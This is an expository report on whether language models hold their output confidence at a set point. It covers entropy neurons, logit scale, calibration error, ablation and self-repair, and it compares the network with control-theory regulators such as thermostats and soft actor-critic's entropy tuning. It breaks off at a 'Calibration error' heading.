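# Do language models hold their output confidence at a set point? Entropy neurons, calibration and homeostasis

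## How a language model expresses confidence, and the question asked here

A language model is a neural network that takes text and estimates the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To generate text, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The output is confident when nearly all the probability is on one token rather than spread across many.

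Researchers studying the internals of trained models have found neurons that seem to affect this confidence and little else. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which sit in the last layer and change how spread out the distribution is while mostly leaving the top token unchanged. They also asked whether models have general-purpose mechanisms for keeping their confidence accurate. The word "regulation" in the title suggests homeostasis, as when a body senses its own temperature and corrects it. It is not at all obvious that a language model does this with its confidence, which might stay steady simply because training set the weights to suitable values, without any sensing or correction.

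A language model's "confidence" can mean the probabilities it assigns to tokens, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), or behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) separate these meanings in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and warn that one can be accurate while another is not. In this report, "output confidence" always means the token probabilities, because entropy neurons act on them.

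### From the residual stream to a probability

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) uses the example "She poured the milk into the", which could plausibly continue with "cup" or "glass". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers, made up of parallel units called heads, move information from one position in the text to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector at each position, so that vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

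*VASAE* (2026), a paper on labelling directions inside models, gives the dimensions of two widely studied networks. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

The last MLP layer makes the final addition to the stream. It typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, which makes 3,072 in GPT-2 Small. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the (normalised) stream, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation *n*. Each neuron also has an output weight vector **w**, which has as many entries as the stream and is fixed after training. The neuron adds *n***w** to the stream, and the layer's output is the sum of these products plus a constant vector. The text therefore determines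 only how far a neuron pushes the stream along the fixed direction **w**. Many newer models use gated neurons, which have two sets of reading weights instead of one (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). They still have a single output vector, so the same description applies.

The stream then goes through the final normalisation. In RMSNorm, the network computes the root mean square σ of the numbers in the stream, divides every number by σ, and multiplies each by a learned gain. LayerNorm, the older version, first subtracts the mean and at the end also adds a learned constant. Among Xu's test models, the Pythia models use LayerNorm, and the Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm. Dividing by σ discards the stream's overall length and keeps its direction. For example, the four-number streams (3, 4, 0, 0) and (6, 8, 0, 0) have root mean squares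 of 2.5 and 5, so RMSNorm turns both into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) before applying the gains.

The unembedding then turns the normalised stream into scores. It is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and multiplying a token's row with the stream, number by number, and adding up gives that token's score, its logit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this step out for a model with RMSNorm, and the result is worth having in view:

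logits = (1/σ) × (sum of the contributions of all layers)

Each layer has its own term in the sum, but all the terms share one denominator, σ. A component can therefore change the logits either by adding to the scores of particular tokens through its own term or by changing σ, which rescales every component's contribution. Entropy neurons affect the logits mainly by changing σ.

Finally, the softmax function converts the logits *z* into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probability of token *t* is p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j).

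### Entropy and the logit scale

Suppose the vocabulary contained only "cup", "glass" and "bowl", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The entropy of a distribution is H = −Σ p ln p, which here is 0.83 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and largest when all tokens are equally likely. That maximum is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, for three tokens, and about 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary.

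Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, because softmax depends only on differences. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. Multiplying every logit by a common factor, the logit scale, stretches or shrinks all these differences together:

| Factor | Logits | "cup" | "glass" | "bowl" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 |
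| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |

"Cup" ranks first and "bowl" ranks last in every row, and only the spread changes. Engineers apply the same operation from outside the network when they set a model's "temperature", which is one divided by this factor.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this holds for any set of logits. Entropy changes with the scaling factor β at the rate −β Var(z), where Var(z) is the variance of the original logits, weighted by each token's probability. A variance is never negative, so a larger factor can never raise the entropy. The same rescaling has a larger effect in contexts where the variance is larger. In the example the variance is 0.42, and cutting the factor by one per cent raises the entropy by about 0.004 nats. Where one token already holds almost all the probability,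 the variance is close to zero and a small change of scale barely changes the entropy.

Rescaling the logits also changes a model's confidence while changing unusually little else. Mattei and Loureiro start from the probabilities (0.01, 0.09, 0.9), whose entropy is 0.36 nats, and raise the entropy to 0.9 nats by multiplying the logits by about 0.37. For the flatter distribution (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), at 1.08 nats, a factor of about 3.98 lowers the entropy to 0.9. Of all distributions with the chosen entropy, the rescaled one is closest to the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Apart from adding a constant to every logit, which has no effect, rescaling is also the only linear operation on logits that never changes which token comes first. The logit scale would therefore be the obvious quantity for a network to adjust if it were to change its confidence without changing its predictions.

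Entropy and logit scale are still different. Raising the logit of "glass" from 1 to 2 makes "glass" a more likely candidate and increases the entropy, without changing any factor common to all the logits.

### Calibration

Entropy describes a single prediction, but we need many predictions to judge whether a model's confidence is justified. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every p from 0 to 1, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. In next-token prediction, the confidence is the probability of the most likely token, and the prediction is correct if that token comes next.

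*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) calls this confidence calibration, since it concerns only the most probable token. Full calibration is stricter and requires the probabilities of all the tokens to match the observed frequencies.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each:

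ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions fall into a bin with an average confidence of 0.9, and 480 of them, or 80%, are correct. The other 400 have an average confidence of 0.6, and 260 of them, or 65%, are correct. Weighting each bin's error by its share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the errors don't cancel because ECE uses their absolute values.

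Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how one draws the bins, and that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. A model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Low-entropy predictions can be well or poorly calibrated. For example, a model might read two texts and, at every position in both, assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to three candidate tokens, giving an entropy of 0.22 nats. In the first text, the top token is right 95% of the time, so the ECE is zero. In the second, which comes from a field the training data barely covered, the top token is right only 70% of the time, so the ECE is 0.25. The distributions are identical, so telling the two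 cases apart requires checking which tokens actually followed. Multiplying the logits by about 0.41 would lower the top probability to 0.70 and raise the entropy to 0.81 nats. This would remove the calibration error on the second text but create an error of 0.25 on the first.

### Removing a component

Researchers measure what a component contributes by replacing its output during a run and comparing the predictions with those of the intact model. This is called ablation, and the result depends a good deal on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the current token, an average of 1 over a large sample of text, and 2.2 on another input drawn at random. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which subtracts 3 times the neuron's output weight vector from the residual stream. Mean ablation sets it to 1 and subtracts 2 times the vector. Resample ablation sets it to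 2.2 and subtracts 0.8 times the vector. Because a single draw is noisy, experimenters repeat resample ablation with many inputs and average the effects.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neuron's resting state. If a neuron's activation never comes near zero in ordinary use, setting it to zero puts the network in a condition that training never prepared it for. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal operation, but they remove less. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete the information that varies between inputs and preserve whatever is constant. So if a neuron raised entropy through the same activation on every token, it would appear to do nothing under mean ablation.

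*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all three methods on a single axis, according to how far each displaces the signal the component carries. Two studies may disagree about a component only because they displaced its signal by different amounts.

The other distinction, which McGrath and colleagues borrow from causal inference, is between total and direct effects. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the intact run, so that only the ablated component's own contribution to the logits is removed. Only the final normalisation lies between a neuron in the last MLP layer and the logits, so Stolfo and colleagues measure the neuron's direct effect by holding the LayerNorm denominator at its original value. Any difference between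 the two effects must then come from LayerNorm's division.

Earlier in the network, the gap can have many causes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, downstream changes have made up the other 0.3.

### The question

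Trained models often behave like this, in that removing a component harms them less than its direct effect would suggest. Researchers call this self-repair, though using that name somewhat prejudges the cause.

Studies of self-repair have mostly tracked the logit of one token, or the gap between the logits of a few. Confidence depends on the whole distribution, so it may not recover when those logits do. A logit could return to its old value while the distribution stays flatter than before, or the entropy could return to its old value with a different token now the most likely. We therefore need to ask separately whether confidence recovers after a disturbance and, if it does, whether that is because some part of the network responds to how far confidence has moved and pushes it back.

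## Homeostasis, redundancy and passive buffering told apart

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis in the 1920s for the way a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water content steady. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described the pattern these examples share. When a disturbance begins to push a vital quantity outside its normal limits, the start of that change triggers a mechanism that opposes the disturbance, so the quantity moves less than it otherwise would.

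In Ashby's account, blood glucose has to stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls below about 0.07, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen into glucose. When it rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood. Above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys also pass some into the urine. The organs respond to the glucose level itself, whether a long run or a missed meal lowered it.

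Ashby also quotes Cannon's argument that in a body, which is made of unstable material and constantly disturbed, "constancy is in itself evidence that agencies are acting or ready to act". This is reasonable for a body, which would soon cool down or dry out if nothing prevented it, but it doesn't apply to a trained network, because nothing disturbs the weights in ordinary use. We therefore have to disturb the network to find out whether anything regulates its confidence.

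### The parts of a regulator

A regulator holds a quantity at a reference value, using a sensor that measures the quantity and an actuator that can change it. In a home heating system, these are the room's temperature, the thermostat setting, the thermometer and the heater. The difference between the setting and the thermometer's reading is the error, which drives the heater.

The parts are not always so easy to identify. Ashby describes Watt's governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weights, which swing further apart as it speeds up. Their separation controls the throttle, so a faster engine gets less steam and slows down. No dial sets the intended speed, which depends on the size of the weights and how the linkage connects them to the throttle. A network could likewise have a reference value for its confidence that no single neuron represents,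 so failing to find such a neuron would not rule out regulation.

To show that a system contains a loop, Ashby varies one quantity at a time and holds the others fixed. With the steam flow fixed, changing the engine's speed changes the distance between the governor's weights, but changing the distance does not change the speed. Repeating this for the other pairs shows that speed affects distance, distance affects steam flow, and steam flow affects speed, which closes the loop. The direction of each effect matters too. If someone fits one part the wrong way round, a small rise in speed lets in more steam, which raises the speed further.

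Some component also has to respond to the sensor. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of self-regulation in artificial agents, separates internal variables that directly influence control from "passive telemetry", which does not. A thermometer on the wall is telemetry if no heater responds to it. Similarly, a researcher may be able to predict the output entropy from the residual stream in a middle layer, but this only shows that the information is there, and it counts as sensing only if some component responds to that information.

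How well a regulator works depends on its gain, G, which is the amount of correction it produces for each unit of error. Suppose the weather turns cold enough to lower a room's temperature by d = 10 °C, and the thermostat supplies G degrees' worth of extra heat for each degree the room is below its setting. If the room settles x degrees below the setting, then

x = d − Gx, and so x = d/(1 + G)

With a gain of 9, the room ends up 1 °C too cold instead of 10 °C, so the thermostat removes 90% of the disturbance. A gain of 1 removes half of it, and a gain of 99 removes 99%. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, derive the same division by 1 + G for control systems in general by following the signal once around the loop. They point out that without feedback, G is zero and the disturbance alone determines the result.

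The deviation never reaches zero, because the last degree of error keeps the extra heating on. That 1 °C of error, multiplied by a gain of 9, supplies the missing 9 °C. This is typical of a proportional regulator, whose correction is proportional to the error. Such a regulator also tolerates worn parts. If the heater weakens and the gain drops from 9 to 8, the deviation grows only from 1.0 to 1.1 °C.

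### Spare heaters, thick walls and timers

Now suppose the room has no thermostat, only a main heater that runs at a constant rate and keeps the room at 20 °C by day. The owner could make the temperature steadier in several ways without measuring it.

A spare heater that switches on when the main one loses power is an example of redundancy. It protects the room against the loss of a part, but its switch detects only an electrical fault, so the spare stays off when an open window cools the room. Some spare parts don't need a switch. If two pumps each supply enough water to keep a tank filled to its overflow pipe, removing one doesn't change the water level.

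Biologists often use the word "redundancy" more narrowly. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, uses it for repeated copies of one structure, such as two engines on a boat, and uses "degeneracy" for different structures that can do the same job, such as sails and oars. In either case, losing one part does little harm. Degeneracy is harder to find in a neural network, because an attention head and an MLP neuron that can both raise the entropy look nothing alike, while two neurons with nearly the same weights are easy to spot.

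Thick walls are a passive buffer. Suppose they slow heat loss so much that, 24 hours after the weather changes, the room's temperature has moved only 63% of the way to its final value. A 12-hour night that is 10 °C colder than the day then cools the room by about 3.9 °C. If the cold lasts for three days, the room cools by 9.5 °C, because nothing has added heat. The walls also have no reference value, and would keep the room near 14 °C just as well as near 20 °C.

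Life Lines' *historical perspectives on homeostasis* (2019), a physiology blog post, gives hair as an example of a buffer because it reduces the loss of body heat. Ashby describes how small muscles raise an animal's hairs when it is chilled, so that they trap more air. This response to cold is part of a regulator, unlike the coat itself.

A heater that turns on at sunset can add heat before the room has cooled, because it responds to a sign that cold is coming rather than to the room's temperature. Engineers call this feedforward compensation. Life Lines gives the example of the stomach preparing for a meal at the sight of food. Powers and colleagues suggest how an animal could learn such a response. If a tone regularly comes before cold air, the tone alone may eventually make the animal shiver before its body has cooled.

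Feedforward can cancel a disturbance completely, which a proportional regulator never does, but only if its response is the right size. If the sunset heater adds 10 °C on a night that would have cooled the room by only 6 °C, the room ends up 4 °C too warm. If the heater wears out and adds only 8 °C, the room is 2 °C too cold on every ordinary night, and nothing corrects the error.

The table compares the four arrangements. Each of the first three disturbances would cool the unprotected room by 10 °C, and the mild night would leave it at 20 °C. The thermostat controls a second, adjustable heater with a gain of 9.

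| Added to the room | Cold night | Window open at noon | Main heater fails | Mild night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 °C too cold | 1 °C too cold | 1 °C too cold | no change |
| Spare heater | 10 °C too cold | 10 °C too cold | no change | no change |
| Thick walls | 3.9 °C too cold by morning | 10 °C too cold | cools slowly by 10 °C | no change |
| Heater on at sunset | no change | 10 °C too cold | 10 °C too cold | 10 °C too warm |

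The sunset heater does better than the thermostat on a cold night, and the spare heater does better than the thermostat when the main heater fails. An experimenter who tried only one kind of disturbance could easily mistake the sunset heater or the spare for a regulator.

### Finding out whether a system controls a quantity

One approach is to look only at where a system ends up. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an "optimizing system" as one that moves towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, despite perturbations along the way. For example, a program can find the square root of 2 by repeatedly moving an estimate x a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². With Flint's step size, one step takes x from 1 to 1.004, or from 2 to 1.984. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the remaining steps bring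 it back to 1.414. A satellite, by contrast, stays in its new orbit after a push.

A ball in a valley also meets Flint's definition, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Gravity and the valley's shape bring it back without any sensor. Returning to a target state is therefore necessary for homeostasis but not sufficient. Flint treats the difference as one of degree. A barrier would stop the ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The more kinds of disturbance a system overcomes, the harder it is to explain its behaviour by a fixed structure that happens to suit one of them.

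Powers and colleagues describe the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which quantity the system controls, disturbs that quantity, and compares the result with what should happen if nothing opposed the disturbance. The guess was probably right if the system's own actions cancel most of the effect, and wrong if the full effect appears.

For example, one might guess that beavers build dams to silence the sound of running water. That sound normally comes with a leak, so the beavers could be responding to either. When researchers played the sound through a loudspeaker, without a leak, nearby beavers piled mud on the source of the noise. In other experiments that Powers and colleagues cite, rats that had to press a lever for all their food ate 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000.

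Observing a system without disturbing it can be misleading. In a computer demonstration by Powers, moving a mouse changes a ball's position, shape and orientation together, while the program disturbs each of the three separately. The user chooses one and tries to hold it steady. The mouse movements correlate best with the two the user is not controlling. A user who holds the position steady moves the mouse to counter each disturbance to it, so the position barely varies, but the same movements keep changing the shape and orientation. For the same reason, a neuron that regulated entropy well might correlate only weakly with it, and a strong correlation would not show that a neuron regulates entropy.

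The prediction of what should happen without control has to account for passive buffering. Otherwise, a building with thick walls would pass the test for temperature control even if it had no thermostat. Passive buffering is hard to account for in an animal, but in a language model, researchers can hold components at their original values, as they do when measuring direct effects, to find out how much of a disturbance the fixed arithmetic absorbs.

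### Feedback in a network that runs each layer once

A thermostat works because the heat it adds changes its next reading. A language model has no such feedback within a single prediction, because each layer runs once at each position and the logits never return to an earlier layer. Flint therefore classifies a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system.

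However, a system can correct errors without running the same part twice. Suppose a programmer writes out twelve rounds of the square-root program as twelve separate lines, each starting from the previous line's estimate. The program no longer loops, but if an error enters at line 3, lines 4 to 12 still reduce it.

The layers of a language model could provide similar feedback across the network's depth instead of over time, since each layer reads a residual stream that earlier layers have already changed. If an early layer pushed the confidence too high and each of the next five layers removed 30% of the remaining error, about 17% of the original error would be left (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

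When only one layer remains, it can correct the error only once. If it removes a fraction *g* of the error, 1 − *g* is left, so *g* = 0.9 leaves 10%, the same as a thermostat with a gain of 9. But the single correction is much more sensitive to its own strength. Weakening the thermostat's gain by a ninth, to 8, raises the remaining error to 11%, while weakening the single correction by a ninth, to *g* = 0.8, doubles it to 20%. The single correction therefore works well only if training has set its strength accurately.

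This matters for entropy neurons because they sit in the last MLP layer. All the neurons in that layer read the same input, so none of them can respond to what the others add or to the final entropy. At most, they could respond to the entropy implied by the residual stream as it enters the layer. They could then correct a disturbance from an earlier layer, but not one that arises in their own layer or after it. The final normalisation comes later, but it responds to the size of the stream, not to the entropy.

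Generating text creates a loop over time, because the software feeds each chosen token back into the model. Attention also gives later positions access to some of what the network computed at earlier ones. But a single chosen token carries little information about how spread out the distribution was, and the software never feeds back the probabilities of the other tokens. When researchers measure predictions on a fixed text, this loop is absent, because the next token is the same whatever the model predicted.

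Training is also a feedback loop, but on a much longer timescale. It compares predictions with the tokens that follow and adjusts the weights. Ashby warns against confusing two meanings of "adaptation" that correspond to these two timescales. A species adapts when natural selection gives it the ability to shiver, and an individual animal adapts when it shivers in the cold. Training resembles natural selection. It could produce a network that corrects its confidence during each prediction, or one whose fixed weights give suitable confidence on text like its training data without any correction.

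### A training method that holds entropy at a target

In some AI systems, software measures entropy and returns it to a set value. Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement learning method, in which a network learns by trial and reward which actions to take. The network, called the policy, gives a probability distribution over actions for each situation. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, train the policy to maximise reward plus α times its entropy, where α is called the temperature, so that it keeps trying different actions. Training pushes the policy towards choosing actions in proportion to exp(Q/α), where Q estimates an action's long-run value. A larger α flattens this distribution, just as a higher temperature flattens the softmax of a language model.

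A fixed α does not produce a fixed entropy. Rewards differ in size from task to task, and they change as the policy improves, so the entropy can drift unpredictably during training. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore have the training program adjust α at every training step. The program minimises

J(α) = α × (H − H_target)

where H is the policy's average entropy, which the program estimates from sampled actions. The slope of J with respect to α is H − H_target, so a gradient step of size λ gives the update rule

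α ← α − λ(H − H_target)

For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six action values chosen at each step, the target is −6 nats. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. A value spread evenly over a range of width 0.37 has an entropy of ln 0.37, or about −1, so six independent values total about −6.) If the average entropy falls to −7, α rises by λ, so entropy counts for more and training makes the policy more random. If the average rises to −5, α falls by λ and the opposite happens.

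This has all the parts of a regulator. The average entropy is the regulated quantity, H_target is the reference, the sampled actions provide the measurement, and α is the actuator. Unlike the thermostat with a gain of 9, it does not need a lasting error to sustain the correction, because α accumulates across updates and stops changing only when the average entropy equals the target.

The correction is less symmetrical than the formula suggests, because α cannot go below zero. When entropy is too high, the program can at most stop rewarding it. The task itself pushes entropy down, since a policy that always picks the best action earns the highest reward. Haarnoja and colleagues rely on this and set only a minimum for the average entropy. A thermostat that controls only a heater similarly depends on the room losing heat by itself.

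The target applies to average entropy, so entropy in individual situations can vary. Haarnoja and colleagues call forcing entropy to a fixed value "a poor solution", because the policy should explore more where the best action is uncertain and less where it is clear. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target on a schedule, which makes the policy less random as training goes on.

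All of this regulation takes place in the training program, outside the policy network. Once training ends, α stops changing and the policy's weights are fixed. If damage to the policy then raised its entropy, nothing would bring it back down.

### Five tests for output confidence

For a language model to hold its output confidence homeostatically during a prediction, it would have to pass all five of these tests:

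1. An actuator exists. Some component can change the output confidence, and changing that component alone is enough to do so. A room with nothing but thick walls fails this test.

2. Something senses the deviation. The actuator's activity depends on how far the confidence is from its reference, and this remains true when an experimenter shifts the confidence artificially while keeping the text the same. The sunset heater fails, because it responds to darkness whatever the temperature is.

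3. The response opposes the deviation in both directions. It lowers confidence that is too high and raises confidence that is too low. A component that can only raise entropy may still pass if it does so less when the entropy is already too high, as a heater does in a warm room.

4. It does so whatever the source of the disturbance. Removing an attention head and adding noise to the residual stream should produce similar responses if they shift the confidence by the same amount. In a network that runs each layer once, this can only apply to disturbances that occur before the actuator. The spare heater fails, because it responds only to a power failure.

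5. The quantity returns close to its reference. The comparison is with the deviation that remains when the experimenter holds the actuator at its original activity, so that passive buffering doesn't count as a correction. The formula d/(1 + G) gives a sense of scale. Removing 20% of the deviation corresponds to a gain of only 0.25, and removing 90% corresponds to a gain of 9. In Rushing and Nanda's example of self-repair, where a head's direct effect of 0.5 shrank to a total effect of 0.2, the gain would be 1.5 if feedback were the cause.

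## Which quantity could have a set point: entropy, logit scale or calibration error

Before applying these tests, we have to specify which quantity the network might be holding at a set point. It could be the entropy of each prediction, the logit scale, or the gap between confidence and accuracy. Any one of these could stay steady while the other two changed.

### Entropy

The right entropy for a model's next-token prediction depends on the preceding text. "To be, or not to be, that is the" has one familiar continuation, while "For her birthday I gave my sister a" has dozens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over N tokens has an entropy of ln N nats. The right entropy would therefore be close to zero for the first sentence and, if fifty gifts were equally likely, ln 50, or 3.9 nats, for the second. A network that held its entropy at 2 nats would spread its probability as widely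 as if about seven tokens were equally likely, which is far too many for the first sentence and far too few for the second.

The entropy of a model's output varies widely within a single text. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, gave competition mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens of its reasoning. It was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 nats, roughly the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens, at only 20%. The low-entropy tokens mostly finish a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression. The high-entropy ones are often words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", where the reasoning can change direction. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same lopsided distribution in two other collections of mathematical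 reasoning, where the top 0.5% of tokens have entropies above about 1.55 and 1.60.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether these peaks mark real forks in the reasoning or just the model's uncertainty. Either way, the differences in entropy between positions seem to be useful. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature separately for the 20% of positions with the highest entropy and for the rest. Lowering it at the high-entropy positions clearly hurt the model's scores, and raising it at the others could produce nonsense. Pushing every prediction towards a common entropy would cause both problems.

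Mathematical reasoning may exaggerate the contrast because it contains many formulas, but models also predict many tokens in ordinary web text with near certainty. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that as a model sees more of a text, a larger share of its predictions have near-zero entropy, and the rest slowly become more certain too.

### The steady band in human text

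A network could still hold a running average of its entropy steady while individual predictions vary, much as the soft actor-critic program holds an average over situations. There is some evidence of this. In *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 XL the first 256 tokens of Wikipedia paragraphs and measured its entropy over the human-written text that followed. The raw values fluctuated, so they averaged each with the few before it, then averaged the smoothed values across paragraphs. The result was nearly flat after the first few tokens. A band of 1.5 standard deviations on either side, about 2 nats wide in total, contained roughly 87% of the smoothed values. They found similar bands with other models, and in dialogue, stories and summaries.

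The stable entropy hypothesis is that generated text is more coherent and human-like if the model's entropy mostly stays inside this band. Across different ways of choosing tokens, the share of time that entropy was outside the band had a correlation of −0.92 with Mauve, an automatic score for how closely generated text resembles human text.

An older idea gives a reason to expect such steadiness. The most efficient way to send information through a noisy channel is at a constant rate. Genzel and Charniak (2002), in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, proposed that people write this way, so that each word is on average equally hard to predict from everything before it. The models of the time made poor use of long contexts, so they tested the idea indirectly, using the identity

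H(word | all earlier text) = H(word | current sentence) − I(word; earlier sentences | current sentence)

where I is the information that the earlier sentences add. That information should grow as the sentences accumulate. If the left side is constant, the first term on the right must therefore rise through an article, and in newspaper text it did.

Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023) point out in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* that this rise is necessary for a constant rate but doesn't prove that the rate is constant. If the first term rises by 1 bit and the second by 2, the left side falls by 1 bit. They used GPT-2 to estimate the left side directly, from the probabilities it gave to the actual words. Words became much easier to predict over the opening of an article. After that, the average surprise rose and levelled off in one news collection, kept falling slowly in the *New York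 Times*, and rose and then fell in an Arabic newspaper.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Arora and colleagues began measuring after 256 tokens, when the steep early drop in entropy was over and the decline had slowed. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested four models on the same 32-token passages from books and scientific documents, with increasing amounts of the preceding text. Between 16 tokens of context and about 100 kilobytes (some 25,000 tokens), entropy fell by 1.3 to 1.5 bits per token, or about 0.9 to 1.0 nats. From 256 tokens to 384, the context grows by only half, so a decline this gradual would hardly show in a band 2 nats wide.

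### Does the band belong to the text or to the network?

Average entropy could stay steady without any regulation. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that in reasoning text, the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total. The average therefore depends mostly on how often the text reaches a point where it could continue in several ways. If these points come at a steady rate, the smoothed entropy will be steady too.

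The level of the band also changes with the text. Arora and colleagues fitted a straight line to each average, and for GPT-2 XL the line starts at 2.88 nats on Wikipedia and 3.91 nats on fiction. A strong regulator with one fixed set point would keep these two values close together, since the weights are the same. The level differs between models too, as the line for OPT starts at 3.80 nats on Wikipedia. But two models that have learned different things will differ in certainty even if neither regulates it.

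Whether entropy stays in the band depends on how tokens are chosen. Beam search looks for the most probable sequence, and in open-ended writing it tends to produce repetitive text, where entropy falls sharply. With beam search on Wikipedia, GPT-2 XL's entropy was below the band 59% of the time. By contrast, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that entropy rises as base models continue their own randomly sampled text, although the models' loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly.

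Arora and colleagues had to add a controller outside the network to keep entropy in the band. The controller normally picks the most probable token, but samples at random when entropy is above the band. After five consecutive steps with entropy below the band, it goes back and tries a different token. Entropy was outside the band 45% of the time when the top token was always picked, and 12% of the time with the controller. The controller has a sensor, a reference and an actuator, but it works by changing the text that the network reads.

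The collapse of entropy during repetition is strong evidence against a fixed entropy target, but not against a target that depends on the text. Once a text has repeated the same sentence ten times, an eleventh repetition is likely, so low entropy may be the right target there.

### Logit scale

If a network held its logit scale constant, its entropy would still vary with how many tokens the context supports.

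The size of the residual stream, its norm, might seem to be the quantity to hold, since the final normalisation divides by it. But Stolfo and colleagues show that a neuron can add to the norm through the effective null space, the directions that the unembedding almost ignores. Suppose the stream consists of a part of length *r* that the unembedding reads and a part of length *n*, at right angles to it, in the effective null space. Leaving aside LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, the logit scale is then proportional to

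r / √(r² + n²)

With r = 3 and n = 4, this share is 0.6. Raising n to 8 lowers it to 0.35 and flattens the prediction. Doubling both r and n from their original values doubles the norm but leaves the share at 0.6 and the logits unchanged.

Holding the norm steady would therefore not be enough to hold the logit scale steady. In GPT-2 XL, the norm actually grows by about 4.5% per layer. The division in the final normalisation is passive buffering that keeps the total size steady, but not the share that the unembedding converts into logits.

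Some neurons can move that share in either direction. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), raising the activation of one last-layer neuron increased the LayerNorm denominator and the entropy, while raising another's lowered both. The experimenters set these activations by hand, so the results don't show whether the neurons respond to the logit scale in ordinary use.

It would also be strange for a network to hold its logit scale constant, because the right confidence for the same logits can differ between texts. In the earlier example, the model made identical predictions on two texts but needed rescaling only on the one where it was overconfident. To keep its confidence accurate, a network would have to change its logit scale from one text to the other. The scale is therefore more plausible as an actuator than as the regulated quantity.

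### Calibration error

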